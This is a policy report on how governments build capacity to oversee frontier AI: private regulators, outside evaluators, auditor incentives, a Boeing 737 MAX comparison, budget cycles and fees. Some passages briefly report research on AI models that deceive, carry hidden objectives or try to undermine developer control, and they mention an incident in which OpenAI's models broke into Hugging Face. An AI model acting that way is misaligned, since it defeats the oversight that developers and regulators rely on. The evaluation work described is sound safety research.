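3. The private regulator publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer against them once a year.
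4. While the developer is certified, people harmed by somebody else's misuse of its models can't sue it for damages, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The commission regularly audits the private regulators and can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent.

Developers could all pick the most lenient regulator. Ball answers that developers would lose their legal protection if their regulator lost its licence, so a careful developer has a reason to avoid a lax one. But revoking a licence may be too drastic a step to use. If three of the five largest developers had the same private regulator, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits, including any that had done nothing wrong. A commission might well accept mediocre audits to avoid that.

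The commission must also be able to recognise a negligent audit. Ball would give seats to officials such as the director of NIST and to outside academics, but notes that American states have no equivalent of the federal science posts. The scheme therefore still needs some government experts, though fewer than direct regulation does.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. That body answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a public regulator with thousands of its own staff, so it is a good precedent only for governments that already have technical capacity of their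 own.

### What a buyer needs to know

In 1990, the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal influentially defined "absorptive capacity" as a company's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. They thought this ability depended mostly on what the company already knew. On this view, research spending leads to new products and also keeps a company able to understand other people's discoveries.

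Suppose an AI office without a biologist wants to know whether a new model could help a novice make a pathogen. One bidder offers a test of 500 multiple-choice questions for €300,000. Another offers to watch 40 novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks, some with the model's help and some without, for €1.2 million. The second test probably measures the danger more directly, but 40 people may be too few to detect a modest effect. An office that can't weigh these points will tend to choose by price or reputation.

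Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a company could quickly fix a lack of expertise by hiring consultants, since part of absorptive capacity is knowledge of the organisation itself, such as who needs a piece of information and what they could do with it. They also argued that a company that doesn't invest early in a fast-moving field may later miss the signs that it should, and so never catch up. This is one of the better arguments for the view that a regulator's initial level of capacity persists. However, their evidence came from American manufacturers, and a regulator has other ways to learn that it has fallen behind, such as criticism from legislators.

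*Regulatory Capacity* (2026), a George Washington University study, compares how American regulators have dealt with gene therapies and self-driving vehicles. It finds that agencies treat absorptive capacity as a public good, spending their own resources to help outsiders understand and apply new knowledge through methods the study calls "convening" and "seeding". Most companies would not do this. AISI's free testing software has a similar effect, because a university or company that learns to use it becomes a better supplier.

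Outside experts can't settle which agency should act on their advice. In one of the study's two cases, the FDA could fit gene therapies into its existing process for experimental drugs. In the other, responsibility for self-driving vehicles was split between a federal agency, which set vehicle standards, and the states, which licensed drivers. That division made little sense once the vehicle was the driver.

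Von Knebel warns that outside help can increase a regulator's dependence over time if the regulator doesn't build its own knowledge. The FDA avoided this problem in its experiment with Mitre because its own staff had reviewed the same applications and could judge Mitre's work.

### Three ways to use outside evaluators

Governments can pay evaluators themselves, rely on unpaid agreements with developers, or leave developers to hire auditors. The usual terms differ a good deal:

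| | Government contract | Unpaid agreement | Audit paid for by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The government | Each side covers its own costs, though the developer may supply computing power | The developer |
| Who chooses the evaluator | The government | Both sides, since either can refuse | The developer |
| Who owns the results | Usually the government | Usually whoever wrote the report, while the developer keeps its data | Whoever the contract names, often the developer |
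| Who may publish | The government, or the evaluator with permission | The evaluator, within agreed limits | Often only the developer |

In 2025 the EU AI Office invited bids for technical help worth €9.08 million, about a fifth of the money the office started with. It divided the work into six lots, worth about €1.5 million each on average. Four covered the risks that the Code of Practice requires its signatories to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A fifth covered "sociotechnical" risks, and the sixth was for software to run tests on AI agents.

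The Commission writes the specification, scores the bids on quality and price, and signs a contract for each lot. The contractor then works out how a harm might occur, builds tests for it and hands them over. Under the Commission's standard service contracts, the EU owns the results and the contractor needs permission to publish them. The AI Office can therefore reuse a test after the contract ends, if it has someone who knows how to run it and can tell when it is out of date.

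Buying help for the fifth lot also let the office study a wider set of risks than its own mix of cybersecurity staff might suggest. This is an advantage over hiring, because a small office can buy six months of a specialist's time in a subject that wouldn't justify a permanent post. The Commission can also offer an evaluator the use of its legal power to examine a model without the developer's consent, which no private customer can offer.

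Britain used contractors while it was still hiring its own staff. By October 2023 the taskforce that became AISI was working with ARC Evals (now METR), Apollo Research, the security company Trail of Bits and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The taskforce had enough expertise by then to give the contractors useful instructions, and its own staff later took over much of the testing.

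AISI also gives grants, which leave more of the choices to the researcher. Its first systemic safety grants, in 2024, offered up to £200,000 per project. A university that gets a research grant usually owns its results and publishes them, so grants work well for developing new methods but poorly for getting a quick answer about a particular model. Grants can still involve developers' money. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the backers of AISI's £15 million fund for alignment research, which began in 2025.

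**Unpaid agreements.** AISI and its American counterpart get most of their access to unreleased models through unpaid agreements, whose terms are mostly secret. An agreement between two private organisations gives a better idea of what the two sides bargain over. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which the non-profit's staff would spend six weeks inside the company from early December 2026, checking whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

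Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI supplies computing power, equipment and desks. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for redactions. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the models outsiders know least about. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted report, and the published terms don't mention sending it to a government.

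Transluce can at least say publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and whether the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for its team of six, who will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. Officials who read these reports will know something about what is missing from them, which they can't learn from most company safety reports.

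Governments can rely on audits that the developer pays for, which need no public budget and can start at once. But the developer picks the auditor, agrees the scope and usually sees the findings before anybody else, and auditors who publish an embarrassing report may lose the customer. Financial audits work in much the same way, but auditors of American public companies have to follow legal rules on independence, and a public body inspects their work. Congress created that body in 2002, after Arthur Andersen had approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron.

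### Who will judge the auditors?

The White House accord of September 2026 relies on developers to find their own auditors. Each company should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

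On 3 December the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that they also promised to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will check. An experienced auditor could use that month to press for better standards, but a less scrupulous one could help write standards the company already meets. Stan points out that no date is set for the auditors to finish.

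It isn't clear what will count as hiring an auditor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four evaluators for its programme: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the company presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the accord. If so, OpenAI can meet them partly with a six-week pilot for which the evaluator isn't paid. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausibly within the accord, but well short of the "employee-level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

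Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. That may be right, but applying those rules strictly today would exclude many of the people who can do the work. The problem of access is harder to answer, since even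 a perfectly independent METR would have no power to keep it.

Others distrust evaluators for political reasons. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some of them for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety research. A government without its own experts can't easily tell whether such an evaluator's findings are biased or merely unwelcome.

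Some of the loudest calls for rules come from auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that careful auditors need protection from competitors who undercut them with worse work. Both authors work for companies in the audit business, so rules could bring them customers. The argument about undercutting still holds if buyers can't tell good audits from bad.

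There is good evidence from outside AI that private auditors report more accurately when the companies they inspect don't choose or pay them and someone else checks their work. In Gujarat, India, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit whatever the true figure was. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator, published in 2013. For a random group of factories, the regulator's side assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

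Most of this could be copied for AI. The accord's companies could pay into a fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because an engineer can put a probe in a chimney and get a number, while two competent teams can test the same model and honestly disagree about how dangerous it is. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

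Nobody in the American government has clearly taken on the job of judging the auditors. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions a plan for a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. CAISSI has the most relevant staff, but it has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its evaluations. Developers are writing some of the rules themselves. OpenAI has published seven principles for outside assessors, including one that says the company should get time to fix problems before the findings are published (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). This is normal practice for security flaws, but without a fixed time limit it could also delay bad news until after a release.

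### When careful work pays

Suppose an evaluator can save €200,000 by cutting corners, perhaps by running each test once instead of twenty times. If the buyer finds out, the evaluator loses future work worth €1 million. Writing p for the chance of being caught, the expected loss is p × €1 million, so careful work pays only if

p ≥ 200,000 / 1,000,000 = 20 percent.

The chance of catching a cut corner, p, depends largely on the buyer's own expertise. Suppose the buyer examines 40 percent of reports closely, and its staff notice half the cut corners in the reports they examine. Then p is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent. If its staff are weaker and would notice only one in ten, p can't rise above 10 percent even if they examine every report.

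The chance of being caught that makes careful work pay also depends on the size of the penalty and the gain from cutting corners. If evaluators are so scarce that the buyer would have to rehire a disgraced one half the time, the expected penalty falls to €500,000 and the required chance rises to 40 percent. If the buyer is a developer who will pay €300,000 more for a report that finds nothing, the gain from cutting corners rises to €500,000, and the required chance is 50 percent even with the penalty back at €1 million. A law that doubled that penalty would lower the required chance to 25 percent, but someone would still have to detect the careless work.

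Many evaluators took the job because they worry about AI, and would do careful work even if nobody checked. The example has little bearing on them and more on the companies that might enter the market once six of the world's richest firms need auditors by December 31. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, which a competent buyer would catch too.

A government can choose evaluators better by testing bidders before it awards a contract. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model and had no access to its inner workings or training data, failed. A government could give bidders a similar exercise, but it would need a few people able to build the model and mark the answers. The fourth team's failure suggests that even good evaluators need to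 do more than query a model.

### What Boeing's regulator knew

American aviation regulators have relied on manufacturers' own experts for much longer than AI regulators have. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but the law lets it delegate much of the work. Under a system Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and paid the employees who checked designs on the agency's behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this programme.

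Cost was part of the reason. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The first version could move the tail's horizontal stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees and extended the software to low-speed flight, although MCAS relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, which crashed, killing 346 people.

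Several inquiries found that the FAA had understood the software poorly. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the agency had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the agency certification documents detailing the change to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that an organisation's absorptive capacity depends on how well its people pass on what they know.

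Lack of knowledge was only part of the problem. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the responding employees who did the FAA's checks said they felt undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts rightly warned of more, estimating that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency's managers still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

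Another panel, appointed by the Transportation Department, concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and worth keeping. No passenger died in an accident on an American airline between February 2009 and April 2018, a period when manufacturers were doing much of the certification work. Von Knebel's description of Boeing as "essentially regulating itself" understates how much the FAA still did, but it is a fair description of how MCAS got through certification.

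The FAA's technical knowledge had been weak for decades before the MAX crashes. In 1980 a National Academy of Sciences committee, set up after a DC-10 crash, warned that the agency's technical staff were falling behind the manufacturers'. In 1993 congressional auditors found that the agency was delegating up to 95 percent of certification work and not training its own staff well enough to oversee it. This looks like the trap that Cohen and Levinthal described, in which a regulator that delegates difficult work gets less practice at it and then has more reason to delegate. It took two MAX crashes for Congress to make the FAA approve the employees whom manufacturers pick for this work. Congress also barred the agency from delegating its review of critical new design features until the FAA had examined the assumptions behind them.

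The comparison with AI is closest where developers test their own models and regulators read the reports, as in the EU and California. The accord improves on the FAA's system in that outside evaluators are more independent than Boeing's employees were. They aren't on the developer's staff, so the developer can't fire them or block their promotion.

In most other respects, AI regulators are worse placed than the FAA was. The FAA had decades of agreed engineering standards and could refuse to certify an aircraft. A crash also leaves wreckage and flight recorders for investigators to examine, so the world learned what was wrong with MCAS within months. If a careless evaluator misses a model's ability to help with a biological attack, the mistake may go unnoticed until someone uses the model for one. The risk of losing future business therefore gives evaluators little reason to be careful, and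 the buyer's own checks matter more than they did in aviation.

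## How budget cycles shape staffing

A regulator can hire engineers to check a company's claims only after somebody else has approved the money. American agencies get most of their funding a year at a time, British departments get plans covering several years, and the European Union sets its spending limits for seven years. AI developers may release several new models while a regulator waits for its next budget.

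### What the headline figures cover

The figures most often quoted for the three AI bodies measure different things:

| Body | Figure | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | up to $10 million | Fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026) | One year's money |
| AISI | £100 million | April 2023 | Starting money for the taskforce that became AISI |
| AISI | £120 million | October 2026 | An addition to its existing funding, announced as one total |
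| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | Reported in 2025 | Starting money, according to a think tank |

The American figure comes from Congress's explanatory statement for its 2026 spending bill. As quoted by Federal Budget IQ, the statement gives NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and lets it spend "up to" $10 million on the testing centre. Congress had set the same $10 million maximum in March 2024, when the institute was four months old.

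If CAISSI's $10 million is about an eighth of AISI's annual budget, as ABC News reported, AISI gets roughly $80 million, or £60 million, a year. That is close to AISI's own figure of £66 million. Comparing CAISSI's $10 million with AISI's £100 million would exaggerate the gap, because the £100 million was not a yearly budget. The government's April 2023 announcement also gave the taskforce work beyond testing, including helping Britain build its own AI models and try them out in public services.

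That November the government promised to fund the new institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, as long as it could show it still needed the money. No law backs this promise, but it probably reassured recruits more than the £100 million did.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for AISI four days before the Budget of 28 October. The money would raise AISI's yearly funding by about half if spread over four years, or double it if spread over two.

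The AI Office's figure has the weakest source. Transformer took it from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. The Commission said early on that it planned no extra money for the office before 2028, so the office has had to rely on money from existing EU programmes.

### From a budget request to a working tester

NIST's budget request goes through the US Commerce Department and the White House budget office before the president sends it to Congress (Szakal, 2025, *NIST Budget Update*). After both chambers agree and the president signs, officials write a spending plan, which the department and the budget office review and Congress must approve before the money reaches NIST.

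For fiscal year 2027, the administration proposed raising the testing centre's budget from $11 million to $27 million, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. The $11 million may be the $10 million adjusted for inflation. The request was due in early February 2026 but came out on 3 April, according to FABBS's *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026). A House committee approved its version of the spending bill in May. The Senate committee's draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), is dated 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began.

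Congress kept the government open with a stopgap bill, which the House passed on 1 September (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). A stopgap holds agencies at their existing funding and normally bars new projects, so the centre can't yet receive its increase. This one expires on 11 December, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that senators expect another stopgap to last until February or March. The White House has asked for exceptions, including for missile defence and fighting wildfires.

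Even supporters of the centre don't know how much it needs. In June the House science committee unanimously backed a bill to authorise $20 million a year until 2032. An authorisation permits later spending but provides no money. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, proposed raising the figure to $100 million and removing a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. He then withdrew both amendments, admitting that nobody yet knew the right numbers (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

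Suppose the centre's managers had realised in mid-June 2026 that they needed testers for a new kind of risk. The 2027 request was already before Congress, and Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, listed the 2028 request as the next one to prepare. The earliest likely dates would be:

| Step | Time needed | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| Budget request and approval | about 15 months | 1 October 2027 |
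| Recruitment | 101 days | January 2028 |
| Security clearance | about 8 months | September 2028 |
| First useful work | 3 months | December 2028 |

The recruitment time is the Office of Personnel Management's federal average for fiscal year 2023. The clearance time is typical for a top-secret clearance in early 2025, according to the agency that runs the checks. The last three months are an assumption. Testers who could start on unclassified work immediately might produce something by April 2028.

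These dates also assume that Congress passes its spending bills on time, which it rarely does. It finished the 2026 bills at the end of January, four months late, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. A similar delay would push the first useful work to April 2029, and missing the 2028 request altogether would push it to December 2029. The spending plan can add further delay. In mid-June 2026, Gates and Szakal still listed NIST's fiscal 2026 plan as under review, with less than four months of the fiscal year left.

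Anthropic released five main versions of its Claude models between March 2024 and May 2025, about one every three and a half months. At that rate, a company would release eight versions in the two and a half years it takes to get the new testers working, and it would release three more if the centre missed a budget cycle.

The centre can move its existing staff to a new problem without waiting for Congress, so the long wait matters most when nobody on the staff understands the problem. NIST's request for 2027 lists cyber-attacks, chemical and biological threats, and Chinese models as priorities. It was written before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and it doesn't mention loss of control. If the money arrives next spring, the priorities attached to it will be a year old.

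### Longer budgets in Britain and the EU

A British spending review sets each department's spending limits several years ahead. The June 2025 review covered day-to-day spending until March 2029. Parliament still votes on the money each year, but a government with a majority can usually expect to get it.

The chancellor can also add money between reviews. AISI received an extra £120 million three months after the Hugging Face break-in, while the American centre still hasn't received an increase that the administration requested before the break-in. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government provided the first £100 million without waiting for a spending review. Budget cycles therefore seem to delay an agency mainly when no powerful politician wants to fund it quickly.

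The EU's current budget shows the main risk of planning so far ahead. Member states adopted the 2021–2027 spending limits in December 2020, four months before the Commission proposed the AI Act and three years before negotiators agreed on the rules for general-purpose models. They could hardly have set aside money to enforce those rules. They revised the budget in February 2024, but mainly to help Ukraine.

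The Commission can still hire within its budget limits by moving money from other programmes, and it plans to add roughly 40 posts in 2027. But these are contract posts, and the Commission normally employs people on such contracts for no more than six years in total. A tester who starts in 2027 will probably have to win a permanent post by 2033 or leave, taking knowledge that the office paid for.

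In July 2025, the Commission proposed a budget of almost €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034, which the member states must adopt unanimously with the European Parliament's consent. If they give the AI Office too little, it may have to manage until 2034 with only small corrections. They also have to guess what an AI regulator will need eight years ahead, although Obernolte could not say what one would need a year ahead.

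A predictable budget doesn't guarantee fast hiring. The EU has the longest budget cycle of the three but took the longest to fill its senior scientific posts. Its pay and recruitment rules explain the delay better than its budget does.

### What kind of capacity does short-term money buy?

Managers who know only this year's budget have good reason to prefer grants and two-year contracts, which end by themselves, to permanent employees, who must still be paid if the money stops. Managers also need results to show before the next budget request, so they may choose a test they can finish in six months over a better method that would take two years.

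NIST's plans for the $16 million increase partly fit this pattern. The 34 new posts are all permanent and 29 are technical, which doesn't suggest short-term planning. But NIST plans to spend only $5.1 million on pay and benefits in the first year, and about the same on outside services and research contracts. It also expects the posts to be vacant for a quarter of the year on average, so it counts them as 25 full-time staff.

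NIST measures the centre's progress by the number of test reports it publishes. It promises eight reports in 2027 with the extra money and four without, rising to 12 and five by 2029. This target favours quick tests, and the centre can't control whether it meets the target, since the White House told it to stop publishing in June 2026.

The same request would also cut NIST's biotechnology programme by 35 percent and its cybersecurity work by $4.5 million. The centre is supposed to test for biological and cyber risks and would benefit from colleagues who understand them. Congress may not agree to the cuts, since it largely rejected similar ones for 2026, according to FABBS.

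Spending outside the payroll isn't always a sign of insecure funding. AISI had around 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. Even if each cost £100,000 a year, the total would be £25 million, less than half of AISI's budget. Much of the rest presumably went on computing power, contractors and grants. AISI spent this way despite the promise of steady money until 2030, perhaps because testing AI models is expensive.

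The staff cuts of 2025 show another way new teams are vulnerable. According to Szakal, NIST had lost about 420 employees by that May through voluntary departures and dismissals of probationary staff. Probation usually lasts the first year or two of a federal job. The AI institute was little more than a year old, so an unusually large share of its staff were probably still on probation. But the 420 came from all of NIST, and it is unclear how many worked at the institute.

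NIST's AI programme, which includes the centre, had 81 posts in 2025 but the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff. It spent $38 million of the $51 million Congress had given it. It could carry the rest into 2026, but it lost the work that money could have funded in 2025. Congress didn't settle the 2025 budget until March, almost halfway through the fiscal year, and the staff cuts came at about the same time. The late budget and the administration's wish for a smaller workforce could each explain the unspent money, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

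### How drug companies came to pay for reviews

A regulator can avoid depending on a legislature's yearly budget decisions by charging the industry it oversees. In the late 1980s the FDA often took more than two years to decide on a new drug. The agency wanted more reviewers, but Congress was reluctant to pay for them. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies instead, and the agency used the money to hire about 600 more people.

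In return, the FDA agreed that by 1997 it would complete 90 percent of standard reviews within twelve months and 90 percent of urgent ones within six. To keep the fees from replacing taxpayer funding, Congress allowed the agency to collect them only while that funding stayed above a set minimum. Fees now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on medicines for people.

The FDA still depends on Congress, because the fee law expires every five years. In 2022 Congress renewed it on the last possible day, as part of a stopgap funding bill. The current version runs out in September 2027. During a government shutdown the FDA can keep paying reviewers from fees it has already collected, but it can't accept new applications that require a fee.

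### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn showed in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that the deadlines led the FDA to bunch its approvals in the weeks just before them. Drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at any other time. They also had 4.4 times the odds of getting the FDA's most serious type of warning after approval, and 3.3 times the odds that the maker would stop selling at least one form of the drug, such as a particular tablet.

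Safety withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. Drugs with complicated risks may also take reviewers longer, which would put more of them near the deadline even if nobody rushed. But the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, whose reviews had lasted even longer, so difficulty alone is a poor explanation. FDA officials disputed the study's data in a letter to the journal. In 2012 Carpenter and three other colleagues found the same pattern with richer data, and suggested that deadlines cut short discussions at the end of a review.

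Defenders of the fees answer that they ended long delays, which also caused deaths. Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that the typical approval time for a standard new drug had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1 percent in the eight years before the fees to 3.5 percent in the eight years after. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that about 56,000 years of life had been lost to drugs that were later withdrawn, even under pessimistic assumptions.

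Carpenter and the defenders could both be right. Patients may have gained overall from faster reviews, even if decisions made just before a deadline were worse than they needed to be. A 2003 study by Carpenter and other colleagues found that approvals sped up when the FDA had more staff, whether taxpayers or companies paid them. The extra reviewers therefore seem to be the main reason the delays ended, and a legislature could have paid for them without imposing deadlines. However, drug companies might have opposed a fee that came with no promise of faster decisions.

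### A fee for AI developers

A fee would cost AI companies little. If the five leading developers that had testing agreements with the American centre in May 2026 split its requested budget of $27 million equally, each would pay $5.4 million a year. Drug companies pay the FDA's fees because they can't sell a new drug without its approval, but an AI developer could avoid a fee for voluntary testing by refusing the tests. The fee would therefore have to be compulsory.

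The EU already charges large online platforms for the cost of supervising them under the Digital Services Act, up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide annual net income. The fee raised about €45 million for its first full year, nearly as much as the AI Office's reported initial funding. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set no similar fee for developers of general-purpose models. This difference in funding is another possible explanation for why the Commission planned a much larger team for platforms than for AI models, though the commissioner may also have cared more about platforms.

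The rules for such a fee need careful drafting. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions setting the fee for Meta and TikTok, because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court did not object to the fee itself.

Britain has accepted help from companies in a looser form. The October 2026 package includes £100 million of public money for an AI Biosecurity Lab, and HM Treasury says OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The lab will look for biological threats and won't judge its donors, so the conflict of interest is limited. The conflict would be much worse if AISI took such credits, because it tests both companies' models and could lose the credits after an unwelcome report.

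A compulsory fee with a fixed formula largely avoids that problem, because a company has to pay regardless of what the regulator finds. The industry still has some influence, however. The FDA negotiates its review deadlines with drug companies before its fee program is renewed every five years.

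## Which capacities to build first

From January 2027, New York will charge large AI developers for the cost of overseeing them, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A fee like this can fund a new regulator, but the regulator still has to decide which capacities to build first.

A regulator should start early on capacities that are slow to build, that the government can't buy later, and that other capacities depend on. If a mistake would be hard to undo, that is a reason to take longer over the decision. For example, a regulator should start early on hiring the people who will write its definitions, but let them settle the wording late.

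The table lists eight capacities roughly in the order a new regulator should start building them. The times for access and technical leaders come from the British, American and European bodies, and the rest are rough estimates.

| Capacity | Time to build | Can a government buy it later? | What depends on it | How hard is a mistake to undo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast hiring authority | Months if ministers can grant it, years if it needs a new law | No | Everything that needs staff | Fairly easy, but good candidates go elsewhere in the meantime |
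| Access to models and company records | About a year by agreement; over two and a half years in the EU from political deal to legal power | No | Testing, investigations, forecasting | An unused power does little harm, but nobody can take back a leaked secret |
| Respected technical leaders | Months in Britain and America, over two years for the EU's scientific adviser | Partly, through outside advisers | Recruitment, choice of tests and contractors | Hard, because a poor leader's recruits stay |
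| Rule drafters who understand AI | About a year | Partly, as with the EU's Code of Practice | Definitions, reporting forms, enforcement | Hard in a statute, easier in a regulation |
| Contract management | About a year | Partly | All bought testing and advice | Fairly easy, because contracts end |
| Incident investigation | One to two years | Partly | Enforcement, better rules | Hard, because evidence disappears |
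| In-house testing tools and computing power | Weeks for software, a year or more for a secure place to run it | Mostly | Evaluation of models | Easy for software, hard if a test harms outsiders |
| Forecasting of technical change | Months | Yes | Hiring plans, budget requests | Easy until a forecast becomes a legal threshold |

### People or information first?

Petropoulos and Reddel, of the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argue that an AI regulator should recruit skilled people first. They call talent "the number one bottleneck" and quote the American air force strategist John Boyd: "People, ideas, machines – in that order!" Their best evidence is that AISI, in under three months, hired people with more than 50 years' combined experience at leading AI laboratories. They want a strong lead scientist because that person will influence whom the office hires and how it works.

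Later events support a weaker version of this argument. The EU's AI Office recruited several scientists before its safety unit had a head, and American testers kept working after losing two directors. A respected leader probably speeds up hiring but isn't essential to it. The better reason to choose one early and carefully is that a successor will inherit the first leader's recruits.

Even a good leader can do little without permission to hire quickly and pay well, so hiring authority comes first in the table. But a government can lose these hires just as quickly. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) reports that the Biden administration brought at least 200 experts into government to work on AI. Many were still on probation, and so easy to dismiss, when the 2025 cuts came. Langevin says it is now difficult to tell how much of that expertise remains. Governments that hire experts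 quickly should therefore also give them reasonably secure posts.

Winter and Bullock call recruitment "the most important factor" in building government capacity. They also call the power to gather information "one top priority", but they don't rank records above people. Among types of rule, they put duties to report and publish first, then audits.

Hiring and access seldom compete for the same resources. Access needs a law or an agreement with companies, while hiring mostly needs money and flexible personnel rules. If a government has to choose between them in its first AI law, it should choose access. A legislature can increase a staff budget every year but may not revise the law for a long time. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023.

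Before the first reports arrive, a regulator also needs a secure way to receive and store companies' secrets. Winter and Bullock think American states generally can't handle detailed reports securely, and would leave that job to the federal government. States may be able to share a system instead. Keshav Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) suggests a platform that financial regulators already use.

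### Testing and forecasting first?

Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulators should concentrate on forecasting technical change and building tests that can keep up with it. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and many AI rules assume that models become more capable through more computing power at this stage. Caputo argued that developers were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers, which these rules may miss.

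Caputo also wants governments to test each part of the "risk chain", from what a model can do to the harm that might follow. A model may be able to write instructions for making a pathogen, but the regulator also needs to know whether a novice could follow them and get the materials.

Flexible tests are a good aim, but a new regulator can borrow much of what it needs to run them. UK AISI gives away its testing software, and in June 2026 it released parts of the wider system it uses for its own evaluations. Private auditors can also do some of the testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends them partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for technical expertise. A government still needs staff who can judge the auditors' work.

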